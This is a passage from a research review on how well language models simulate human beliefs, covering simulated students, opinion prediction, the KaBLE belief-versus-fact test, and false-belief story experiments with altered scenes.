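Li and colleagues also had the models take the tests as weak, average and strong students. This typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. As a weak student, GPT-5 got 93.9% of the medical questions right, compared with 94.6% without a persona. The most-common-answer explanation works less well here, because a weak student's most likely answer to a hard question is often wrong. But the prompts didn't describe what weak students are like or give examples of their mistakes, and prompts that did might have had more effect.

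The models' own errors did not resemble people's either. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. The models' difficulty estimates also did not track their own errors well. A model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only about 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, but the parallel with people is imperfect. The models' difficulty estimates look like the human bias. However, a doctor who underestimates how hard an exam is for students could still fail it on purpose, while the models score high even when answering as weak students. Li and colleagues suggest that these high scores may come from training that rewards correct answers.

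Other studies distinguish how many errors a model makes from which questions it gets wrong. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports that three models, prompted in various ways, stayed within 14 percentage points of the maximum on SAT algebra whatever kind of student they were playing. One method produced about the right number of errors, but on the wrong questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports the reverse problem. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 reproduced the order of difficulty well, with a correlation of 0.83, but its difficulty values were typically off by 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2.

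Weaker models sometimes seem to simulate people better. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models played classes of up to 300 pupils at four skill levels, and the share of simulated pupils who answered a question correctly partly tracked the share of real pupils who did. Models that had trouble answering the questions on their own tended to match the real pupils better. These simulations can help estimate how hard a test is, but they are poor evidence that a model represents what a pupil believes, because a model that can't solve a problem can get it wrong without setting any knowledge aside.

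There is less evidence about whether models choose the wrong answers that a real person would choose, and it isn't encouraging. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) points out that some simulators assume students differ only in how often they make mistakes, not in which mistakes they make. It also cites a finding that models asked to write wrong options for maths questions produced mathematically valid ones that didn't reflect real students' misconceptions. *StudentSim* (2026) cites similar mismatches in the types of error that simulated students make. Pat's mistake may be unusually easy to predict, because textbooks often discuss the belief that heavy things fall faster.

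Most proposed solutions don't rely on the model to set its knowledge aside. In Balog and Bakken's method, the model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, then has to answer using only those. This brought the scores much closer to the pupils'. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, a separate model of what the student has mastered determines the answer, and *StudentSim* trains each simulator on one real learner's records.

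### Predicting real people's opinions

A description of a person can also help a model predict what that person thinks. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested this on 5,775 users of Debate.org, a website where people voted on propositions such as "Euthanasia should be legal" and "Bishops are more valuable than knights in chess". Nine fairly small open models predicted whether a user agreed with a proposition. They received no information about the user, demographic details such as age, religion and income, the user's earlier stances, or both kinds of information. Malone and colleagues left out earlier stances on very similar propositions so that the model couldn't copy the answer.

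| Information about the user | Average of nine models | Best model (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| Both | 57.8 | 63.5 |

The scores are macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to "agree" and "disagree". Random guessing scores about 50. Demographics helped most with politics and religion. Earlier stances were more useful for subjects such as sport and entertainment, where it is hard to predict what someone likes from their age or income. For some subjects, models made worse predictions with both kinds of information than with only one.

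So the models used the descriptions, but they were far from predicting each person's views accurately. We can't tell from this how much of the shortfall is due to the models, because people are hard to predict. Someone who learned that a stranger was a 23-year-old agnostic libertarian might not do much better at guessing whether the stranger prefers bishops to knights. Asking people to make the same predictions would help.

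### Denying a belief the speaker has just stated

In these experiments the model has to work out what someone believes. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a test called KaBLE in which the speaker simply says so. They started with 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history, medicine and mathematics. Half are true, and the other half are versions that they made false by changing a detail. They put each sentence into 13 templates, which makes 13,000 questions. Three types of question matter most here, where X stands for the sentence:

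| Task | Form of the question | Right answer if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a fact | I believe that X. Is it true that X? | No |
| Confirm the speaker's belief | I believe that X. Do I believe that X? | Yes |
| Attribute a belief to a third person | Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X? | Yes |

Other templates replace "believe" with "know", or concern what one person knows about another's knowledge.

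Models often get the second type of question wrong, even though the answer is in the sentence before the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, give an example from Gemma 3 12B. A speaker says they suppose that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and then asks whether they suppose this. The model replied that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule and that the pope was Urban II, concluded that the statement was false, and answered no. It was right about the history, but the question was about the speaker's belief.

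In the 2024 version of the study, which covered 15 models, accuracy on false beliefs was 54.4% when the believer was "I" and 80.7% when it was a third person. Suzgun and colleagues published a larger version, with 24 models, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Its press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and later models. The older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and the newer models were 34.3% less likely. For third-person beliefs, the figures were 15.5% and 1.6%.

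The newer models were almost always right about the false beliefs of a third person like Mary, but had hardly improved on those of the user. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they correctly attributed false beliefs to third persons 95% of the time, but to the user only 62.6% of the time. GPT-4o got 98.2% of true first-person beliefs right and 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% on true first-person beliefs to 14.4% on false ones.

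### A missing belief or a habit of correcting people

James Zou, the KaBLE study's senior author, takes the results to mean that models lack "a complete or consistent mental model" of the user. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), he says that if you tell ChatGPT you believe humans use only 10% of their brains, and then ask what fraction you believe we use, it will explain that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering the question.

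However, the third-person results show that the models can probably represent at least some false beliefs, since newer models have little trouble when Mary, rather than the user, believes the same false sentences. The difference could come from training, because developers want assistants to correct users' mistakes, and Mary isn't in the conversation to be corrected. Dolan likewise attributes the failures to a "corrective" bias that probably comes from training for accuracy and helpfulness.

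Nguyen and Salim tested this explanation on ten open-weight models. They added a sentence to the prompt which said that the model's job was not to check facts but to answer the question about the user's stated belief. For four ways of expressing a belief ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), average accuracy on false beliefs rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction to check the facts first reduced it to 37.2%. The table shows the percentage of "I believe" questions that the smallest and largest model of each family got right:

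| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

An instruction like this can't give a model an ability it lacks, so most of these models could already answer the question but were answering a different one. Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. Size and release date don't explain which models show it. The largest Qwen 3.5 model, from 2026, did much worse than the smallest Gemma 3 model, from 2025.

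The models' written reasoning also fits this explanation. When a model checked the facts in its reasoning, it got 25.1% of questions about false claims right, compared with 75.8% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, and some prompts may have encouraged both the checking and the wrong answer. To get more direct evidence, Nguyen and Salim reduced the models' attention to the claim while the models wrote their answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at recognising false claims fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models improved little or not at all.

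I find the results for different verbs more informative. When the speaker "vaguely remembers" something, accuracy is 50 percentage points higher if the claim is true. When the speaker "seriously doubts" something, accuracy is 14 points higher if the claim is false. A model would produce this reversal if it were answering whether the speaker is right, because a speaker who doubts a false claim is right.

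The wording of the questions may also contribute. People rarely ask someone else to confirm what they themselves believe, so a model might reasonably take "Do I believe that X?" as a clumsy way of asking whether X is true. "Does Mary believe that X?" is a more normal question. Adding "really" can make the first version even more misleading, because in ordinary conversation the word often invites someone to reconsider. Dolan reports that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question became "Do I really believe". Having people answer the same questions would show how much of the gap is due to the wording. This objection applies less to Zou's example about the brain, but that is only one example.

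The failure matters to the user even if it is just a habit. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* that a system should first register what the speaker believes and then check whether it is true. A tutor needs to do both, since it is hard to correct a student's misconception without first recognising it.

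These studies leave two gaps. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, and the models named in reports of the journal article, such as Claude 3.7 and o3-mini, are now several generations old. Also, the right answer to the confirmation questions is always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. The instruction not to check facts might therefore have worked partly by making the models more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which a model that simply agreed would get wrong.

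## Inferring a belief from what a character saw

In the KaBLE questions, the speaker states the belief outright, but in a moved-object story the reader has to infer where a character thinks the object is from whether the character saw it move. Language models have become much better at this since 2022, but most of the detailed evidence comes from models far weaker than today's best.

### Scoring a story

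Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote a set of stories that later studies have reused. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. In the false-belief version, he goes to get something to eat, and Anna moves the book from the box to the basket while he is away. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it before he goes. In both versions, he comes back wanting to read. The sweater is there so that the story mentions both locations equally often.

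Suppose a model reads each version, followed by "Sean thinks the book is in the", and gives these probabilities for the next word:

| Version | P(box) | P(basket) | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief (Sean was away) | 0.6 | 0.3 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| True belief (Sean watched) | 0.2 | 0.6 | log ⅓ = −1.10 |

The model is right both times. The difference between the two log odds, 0.69 − (−1.10) = 1.79, measures how much the model's prediction depends on what Sean knows. "Box" goes from twice as probable as "basket" to a third as probable, a sixfold change in the odds, and log 6 is 1.79. The log odds don't include the remaining probability, which belongs to other words.

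One pair of stories could give a gap like this because of some quirk of wording. Trott and his co-authors' solution is to use all 16 versions of each story and fit a formula of roughly this form:

log odds = a + b × (Sean watched) + c × (the last sentence describes an action) + d × (the story mentions the box first) + e × (the story mentions the box last)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In the example, b is −1.79. The formula also allows a and b to differ from story to story. If the formula fits significantly worse without b, the language model counts as sensitive to knowledge states.

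### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the argument in *PNAS*

The 2022 study tested text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that wrote the stories about Pat. The model's predictions varied with what the character knew, and it gave the right location the higher probability in 74.5% of passages. When it could generate any word, it was right 73.4% of the time. The original GPT-3, without instruction tuning, scored 60.4%, and the smallest models in the family did no better than chance.

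The figure of about 83% for people comes from the same study. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613. Most of the others had failed a check on where the object was at the start or the end of the story. Without that check, 73.1% of the people who named one of the two locations named the right one, slightly worse than GPT-3. The exclusions are reasonable, because three quarters of the wrong answers to the check named neither location, which suggests that people weren't reading. But GPT-3 failed the same check on 14% of items and its score includes every passage, so only the people had to show that they had followed the story.

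In February 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski posted a preprint arguing that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. He revised it heavily and published the final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), in *PNAS* in 2024. In that version, he tested 11 models on 20 moved-object tasks and 20 mislabelled-container tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories in August 2021.

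In one moved-object task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. In three control stories, John's belief is true because he watches the move, Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark takes the cat out to play and then puts it back in the basket. Swapping the box and the basket gives four more stories. After each story, the model completes one sentence about where the cat really is ("The cat jumps out of the") and one about where John thinks it is ("John will look for the cat in the"). A model gets credit for the task only if it completes all 16 sentences correctly.

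GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in the studies that Wellman and colleagues pooled. It solved 90% of the mislabelled-container tasks but only 60% of the moved-object tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and models from before 2022 solved none.

The scoring may exaggerate the differences between models. If a model completed each of a task's 16 sentences correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others, it would solve the task with probability p¹⁶. Solving 75% of tasks would then require completing 98.2% of sentences correctly, and solving 20% would require 90.4%. Errors probably cluster in certain stories, so the true rates are likely to be a little lower. Kosinski points out that the scoring is also stricter than in most studies of children, so "the level of six-year-olds" may understate GPT-4's performance on these stories.

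The last version of GPT-3, davinci-003, solved 90% of the tasks in their original form, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories in response to reviewers, and 20% once it also had to pass the true-belief controls. Much of its early success therefore did not depend on distinguishing characters who knew the truth from those who didn't. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%.

Kosinski also fed GPT-4 the story about the cat one sentence at a time. Once John had put the cat in the basket, GPT-4's probability that he would look there rose to nearly 100%. After Mark moved the cat, that probability stayed near 100% and the probability that the cat would jump out of the basket fell to zero, as they should have.

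He considers three explanations: the models remembered the answers, they used some pattern in the language, or they tracked what the characters believed. When the preprint came out, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis favoured the first, suggesting that GPT had read articles about these tests and "may have memorized the answer[s]" (quoted in Gilson 2023, *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*). Because the stories were new, word-for-word recall is unlikely, and a remembered answer to the false-belief version would be wrong in the controls. But the stories keep the familiar plot, and a model could have learned that plot, including how it changes when the character is told the truth.

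Kosinski's statistical argument for a single underlying ability is weaker. Scores on the two types of task had a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 models, and he infers from this that one factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. But the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language skills would improve together over that range.

His paper presented a choice between concluding that theory of mind had emerged in language models and concluding that the classic tests don't measure it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe this choice as controversial in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. In a letter to *PNAS*, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) resist both conclusions for now. They compare the problem with research on animals, where a long-standing rule of thumb is to prefer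 the simpler psychological explanation and researchers build a case from many different experiments.

In the letter, Pang and colleagues mainly suspect that developers trained the newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks, because the scores rose so suddenly. They give no direct evidence of this, but they propose tests. A model trained on such stories should wrongly attribute false beliefs to characters when a story has a familiar structure, for example when a label is wrong but the container is transparent. They also suggest using tasks with radically different patterns, and giving older models further training on such tasks. If that greatly improved the older models' scores, patterns in the training data could explain the results.

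Tomer Ullman altered the stories by making the container transparent, and davinci-003 failed the altered versions. Kosinski does not seem to have published a reply, but his paper had already discussed transparent containers. He objected that a model might fail because it doesn't understand transparency, just as a child might fail an intelligence test because it mentions a regatta. Researchers can check this by asking the model whether someone could see what is in the container. If it answers yes and still attributes a false belief to the person, the objection doesn't work. Kosinski also does not regard exposure to similar stories as a flaw. He hypothesizes that models acquire the ability by reading about people with different beliefs, much as children may.

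### Forty-one open models

OpenAI has since withdrawn text-davinci-002, so nobody can repeat the 2022 experiment on it. Partly for this reason, Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, whose size and other properties are public, on the same 192 passages in February 2026. The models come from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5) and include base and instruction-tuned versions.

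After correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to whether the character knew about the move, all in the right direction. Across all the models, the character's watching the move divided the odds of the old location by about 4.5 on average (a drop of 1.5 in log odds). Average accuracy was only 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two locations. The best models were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in 2022 and eight points below people.

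A model that failed the sensitivity test may still be slightly sensitive, because the test used only 12 basic stories and could have missed a small effect. A model could also pass without being very accurate. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, one of seven large models that the researchers tested as a separate group, counted as sensitive although it was right only 57.8% of the time.

Larger models were generally more accurate, with accuracy rising by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text and instruction tuning had no significant effect after accounting for size, and the three factors together explained 44% of the variation between models. The trend should not be extrapolated very far, though. The seven separately tested models, which included versions of Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were all sensitive, but the best of them scored 73.4%, slightly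 less than a model about a fifth of its size.

Trott and colleagues tested 21 instruction-tuned models to see whether they had done badly because they had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question. Asking "Where does David think the wine is?" raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 62%, but didn't help the best models.

### What the word "thinks" does

Half of the 192 passages end with a belief, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the", and half with an action, such as "Sean goes to get the book from the". The right answer is the same for both, since Sean will look where he thinks the book is. But GPT-3 leaned towards the old location after "thinks" and towards the real one after an action. Changing "thinks" to an action lowered the log odds of the old location by about 2.9.

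A preference like this can ruin a model's accuracy without changing its sensitivity at all. Take the log odds from the worked example, and suppose that "thinks" adds 1.5 to them while an action subtracts 1.5:

| Last sentence | Sean was away | Sean watched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sean thinks the book is in the" | 2.19 (right) | 0.40 (wrong) | 1.79 |
| "Sean goes to get the book from the" | −0.81 (wrong) | −2.60 (right) | 1.79 |

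The model now gets half the passages wrong, although whether Sean watched matters exactly as much as before. It looks good at false beliefs and bad at true ones after "thinks", and the reverse after an action.

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Tom Kouwenhoven, Michiel van der Meer and Max van Duijn found this pattern in 17 open-weight models tested on the same passages. Larger models did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones, and the word "thinks" had the same effect. They conclude that scale does not straightforwardly improve theory of mind, and that a model deserves credit for it only if it does well in both conditions.

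The table shows how often four sizes of OLMo 2 chose the old location at the end of their initial training, calculated from the reported accuracy figures. A model that followed what the character saw would choose the old location 100% of the time when the character was away and never when the character watched.

| Parameters | Last sentence | Character was away | Character watched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
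| 1 billion | action | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 1 billion | "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 |
| 7 billion | action | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| 13 billion | action | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 32 billion | action | 83% | 25% | 58 |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |

After an action, the 7-billion model almost always named the place where the object really was, whatever the character had seen. After "thinks", the 13-billion model nearly always named the old location, so its 94% on false beliefs is much less impressive than it looks. The last column removes the effect of such preferences. Averaged over the two sentences, the difference rises with model size from 3 to 15, 28 and 46 points, compared with about 65 for people. Larger models therefore responded more to what the character saw, but they also leaned more towards the old location,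 which lowered their accuracy on true beliefs.

(In this table the 32-billion model does best overall, whereas Trott's team found that the 13-billion one did. The two groups used different stages of training and slightly different ways of scoring words, which may be enough to reverse such a close ranking.)

The word "thinks" can suggest that a belief is mistaken. Linguists call it a non-factive verb because "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" can be true whether or not Bo went, while "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" can be true only if he did. A speaker who is sure that Bo went would normally use "knows", so "thinks" hints that Alex may be wrong. If writers mostly use "thinks" for doubtful or false beliefs, a model can learn this hint from text alone.

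When Trott and colleagues went back to the answers of their 613 participants, they found that people also chose the old location more often after "thinks". This was a new finding about people, and the researchers looked for it only because GPT-3 had shown the same bias. On their scale, the effect in people was −1.0, almost exactly in the middle of the 41 models' effects. The models' effects varied widely, from −11.7 to +1.5, so the match in size is less striking than it sounds.

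Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the bias by editing a model's activations. They recorded the activations of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B at the end of passages with "thinks" and of matching passages with an action, then subtracted the second set from the first to get a "think" vector. They added this vector to the model's activations while it processed other passages. For each story, they computed the vector from the other 11, so that it could not carry information about the right answer. Adding it to passages that ended with an action made the model better at inferring false beliefs and worse at inferring true ones, much as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

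So the vector seems to shift the model towards the old location in general, without encoding what this character believes. It may also contain more than the meaning of "thinks", because the two kinds of sentence differ in other words too.

Later training changed the bias in different ways. Instruction tuning made models better at false beliefs when the passage ended with an action, which narrowed the gap between the two sentences. Training for reasoning widened it and reduced accuracy on true beliefs. But this scoring method doesn't let reasoning models write out any steps, so the result reflects only their first guess.

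### The strongest models

Neither of the 2026 studies includes the strongest models, because companies keep those models' weights private. The strongest models have been close to perfect on standard stories for some time. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a range of tests, and GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at identifying false beliefs. But the review *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* describes both people and models as at ceiling on the false-belief test. If nearly everyone gets full marks, the test can't show whether a model is as good as people, better, or right for a different reason.

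Some newer tests don't use stories. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, which is no longer among the newest models, at rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5 adapted to opponents of varying sophistication and did better than people.

So 74.5% is a poor guide to what language models can do now. The open models are still useful because researchers can see how size, training text and single words affect them. High scores on standard stories don't show how the strongest models get them, and slightly altered stories test that better.

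### Can language alone teach it?

Psychologists have long suspected that children learn about beliefs partly from language. Children hear verbs such as "know" and "believe", and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home. In conversation, they also constantly find that other people know different things. Children with very little exposure to language develop theory of mind later, and some training studies suggest that hearing language about beliefs improves it. But children also see people search for things, and may be born with some ability to understand beliefs, so it is hard to tell how much language contributes by itself.

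A model trained only on text has no such help. If it becomes sensitive to what characters know, exposure to language is enough to produce at least some of that sensitivity. Children could still learn it in a completely different way.

OLMo 2 is better evidence than the original GPT-3 result that a language model can learn to infer false beliefs from pretraining alone. The GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, had also been trained on examples of following instructions, and the base model did much worse. OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter base model was among the best of the 41 models tested. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched its training data thoroughly and found none of the test stories, though the data could still contain others in the style of Sally and Anne. OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar test after well under 1% of its training text, but did no better than chance on false beliefs until about 12.5%.

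The stronger claim is that language statistics explain everything people do in this task. Trott and colleagues tested it by predicting whether a person would name the old location, first from each model's log odds alone and then also from whether the character saw the move. If language statistics fully explained people's answers, adding what the character saw would not improve the predictions. It improved them substantially for all 41 models, and for the seven larger ones too. The best model's log odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

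The researchers infer from this that human belief reasoning may well depend on something beyond language statistics, such as social interaction or an innate capacity. But the strength of this inference depends on how good the models are. If a model is less sensitive than people, the extra fact will almost inevitably explain some of the variation in people's answers that the model's log odds don't. Better models of the same kind might leave less unexplained, and larger ones did predict people's answers better. The test shows only that the statistics captured by these particular models are not enough to explain people's answers.

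Testing GPT-5 or a stronger model would not settle this very well. If a model were always right, knowing whether the character saw the move might explain little extra, simply because that could be inferred from the model's log odds. The strongest models have also learned from human ratings and other feedback as well as from text, in ways their developers don't fully disclose, so their success can't be credited to exposure to language alone.

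Comparing language models with children is also difficult because the models are trained on far more language. According to estimates that Trott and colleagues cite, children hear about 3 to 11 million words a year. A four-year-old who is starting to pass false-belief tests would have heard 12 to 44 million, whereas GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion, at least 4,500 times as many. The 2026 study found no clear effect of the amount of training text, but all of its models were trained on far more words than any child hears, so its results don't show what they would have learned from a child's share. However, children hear words while watching what people do, and may learn much more from each word. Training models on realistic amounts of language would be a fairer test.

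Even then, people would disagree about what success meant. The 2022 paper describes two opposite positions. On the "duck test" view, if we accept false-belief tasks as evidence that infants or apes represent beliefs, we should accept the same evidence from a model. On the other view, which the paper calls "axiomatic rejection", a system without a body or a social life can't attribute beliefs, so if it passes, the test must be flawed. No behaviour could count against this view. Ullman takes a position in between, on which a test can be valid for people but not for models, because we also care how the answer comes about.

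Trott and colleagues don't choose between these positions, but recommend varying the reason someone can't see, an approach the philosopher Marta Halina proposed for animal studies. A person may have their eyes closed, be looking the other way or be standing behind a screen. These situations have little in common on the surface, so an animal or a model that treats them all alike is more likely to be responding to the fact that the person can't see. The 192 passages don't test this, because in every false-belief version the character is absent when the object moves.

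## Altered scenes that separate belief tracking from shortcuts

A model could get all 192 of those passages right with a simple rule: name the old location if the character was away during the move, and the new one otherwise. The true-belief control doesn't detect this rule, because the character watches the move and the rule gives the right answer there too. Detecting it requires a story in which the character was away but still learns the new location, for example by seeing the object in a glass box as soon as he comes back. Models that do very well on standard stories have often failed stories like this.

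### How to pass without tracking a belief

Word-for-word recall of stories like Sally-Anne, the simplest shortcut, can't explain much of the models' success. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* also includes new false-belief stories with the same logic but different content, and the models did almost perfectly on those too.

A model may instead have learned the plot, in which the character who was away looks for an object where it used to be, and can apply it to any names and objects. For mislabelled containers, the equivalent shortcut is to name whatever is on the label. New stories don't rule this out if they keep the same plot, as stories written to test false beliefs usually do.

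Trott and colleagues varied the order of the words, which controls for shortcuts such as naming the first or last place mentioned. To test whether a model is relying on a plot it has learned, researchers have to keep most of the plot and change a detail that gives the character a different belief. The original task uses a false belief to separate what a character thinks from what is true, and an altered story also separates it from what characters in such stories usually think.

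### Ullman's alterations

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) starts from two of Kosinski's stories that davinci-003, which Ullman calls GPT-3.5, had got right. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. Ullman made four changes to each story and recorded the model's probabilities for two completions. The first was about the character's belief ("She believes that the bag is full of"). The second was about what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag, or, in the cat story, about where John will look.

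The table shows the probability of the answer that fits the unaltered story, which is the label for the bag and the old location for the cat:

| Story | Belief | Eating or looking |
|---|---|---|
| **Bag, unaltered** | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
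| **Cat, unaltered** | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are glass and transparent plastic | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the old answer in 15 of the 16 altered completions. In the exception, where Sam could see through the bag, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%. Ullman had originally reported a failure there too, but later found that an extra space he had typed before a sentence had changed the model's answer to "chocolate". This sensitivity supports his view that the model wasn't reasoning about Sam, but it is also a reason not to conclude much from any single completion, including the failures.

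Some of the stories are unclear. If Sam can't read the label or see inside, she has no reason to expect either food, so the best answer is to be unsure, though giving chocolate 98% is still clearly wrong. Ullman also kept the original ending, in which John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. In the phone-call version, this conflicts with what Mark has just told him. The strongest evidence against GPT-3.5 is its answer about Mark, because that question requires no knowledge of glass or labels. Mark put the cat in the box himself, but the model gave a 99% probability that he thought it was in the basket.

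Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. We wouldn't say it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply, because the failure suggests it memorised the answers to the easy questions. However, people who know how to multiply also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, so the argument also depends on why the machine failed.

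He also chose not to publish a program for generating more alterations, because developers could train a model on its output until the model passed without learning anything general. His own stories are now online, so developers could train on them in the same way.

### Larger sets of stories

Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both right only 18.8% of the time when the mislabelled containers were transparent. GPT-4 had solved 90% of Kosinski's ordinary mislabelled-container tasks, so the problem was not limited to weaker models.

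For *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand seven basic scenes and up to ten altered versions of each. Five types of alteration come from Ullman and five are new. In an example of one new type, Esther has told her parents that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she likes. They give her a gift box containing licorice and promise in the card that she will like the present, so she should expect truffles.

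They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024. Each model either answered directly or first wrote down the character's belief after every sentence, following one worked example. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, for the average of the six models and for Llama 3 70B, which did best overall:

| Alteration | Average, direct | Average, step by step | Llama 3 70B, direct | Llama 3 70B, step by step |
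|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Irrelevant details | 67 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Question about another character | 72 | 77 | 93 | 93 |
| A known trickster gives the information | 36 | 61 | 67 | 75 |
| Character infers from past experience | 51 | 52 | 67 | 92 |
| Character filled or labelled the container | 46 | 50 | 43 | 43 |
| Transparent container | 39 | 44 | 43 | 57 |
| Object changes by itself | 56 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
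| Character can't understand the label | 35 | 27 | 25 | 38 |
| Character infers from someone's feelings | 38 | 26 | 50 | 57 |
| "In" becomes "on" or similar | 33 | 24 | 20 | 40 |

Irrelevant details didn't lower Llama 3's accuracy, so a change of wording alone doesn't explain its failures. It did much worse when the change affected what the character could see or work out. It also answered 93% of the questions about another character correctly, so GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark was mostly gone in this open model, released a year later.

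Nickel and colleagues conclude that developers and users should apply step-by-step prompting selectively, because it lowered average accuracy for four types of alteration. But it didn't lower Llama 3's accuracy for any type, so the drops in the average came from the weaker models. The individual scores are also imprecise. Each alteration has at most 14 questions, from seven scenes and their versions with the answers swapped, so one question can change a model's score by seven percentage points or more.

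The models' answers tended to be correct when their written steps gave the correct sequence of beliefs, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58. This suggests that the models often lost track of the character's belief, rather than tracking it correctly and then failing to use it. The correlation can't prove this, because a difficult story might cause errors in both the steps and the answer.

BigToM (2023) uses a language model to generate stories from a causal template, which separates what a character wants, perceives, believes and does from an event that changes the situation. Researchers can then change one part, such as whether the character sees the event, and know which other parts should change as a result. Newer models score highly on BigToM. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces results for ten models, including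 GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which all scored between 93% and 99% on a corrected version.

ExploreToM (2025) searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. Its program builds them by combining simple actions, such as leaving a room or moving an object, and keeps a record of what each character knows. However, a story that is hard for one model can still contain a shortcut that the model hasn't learned.

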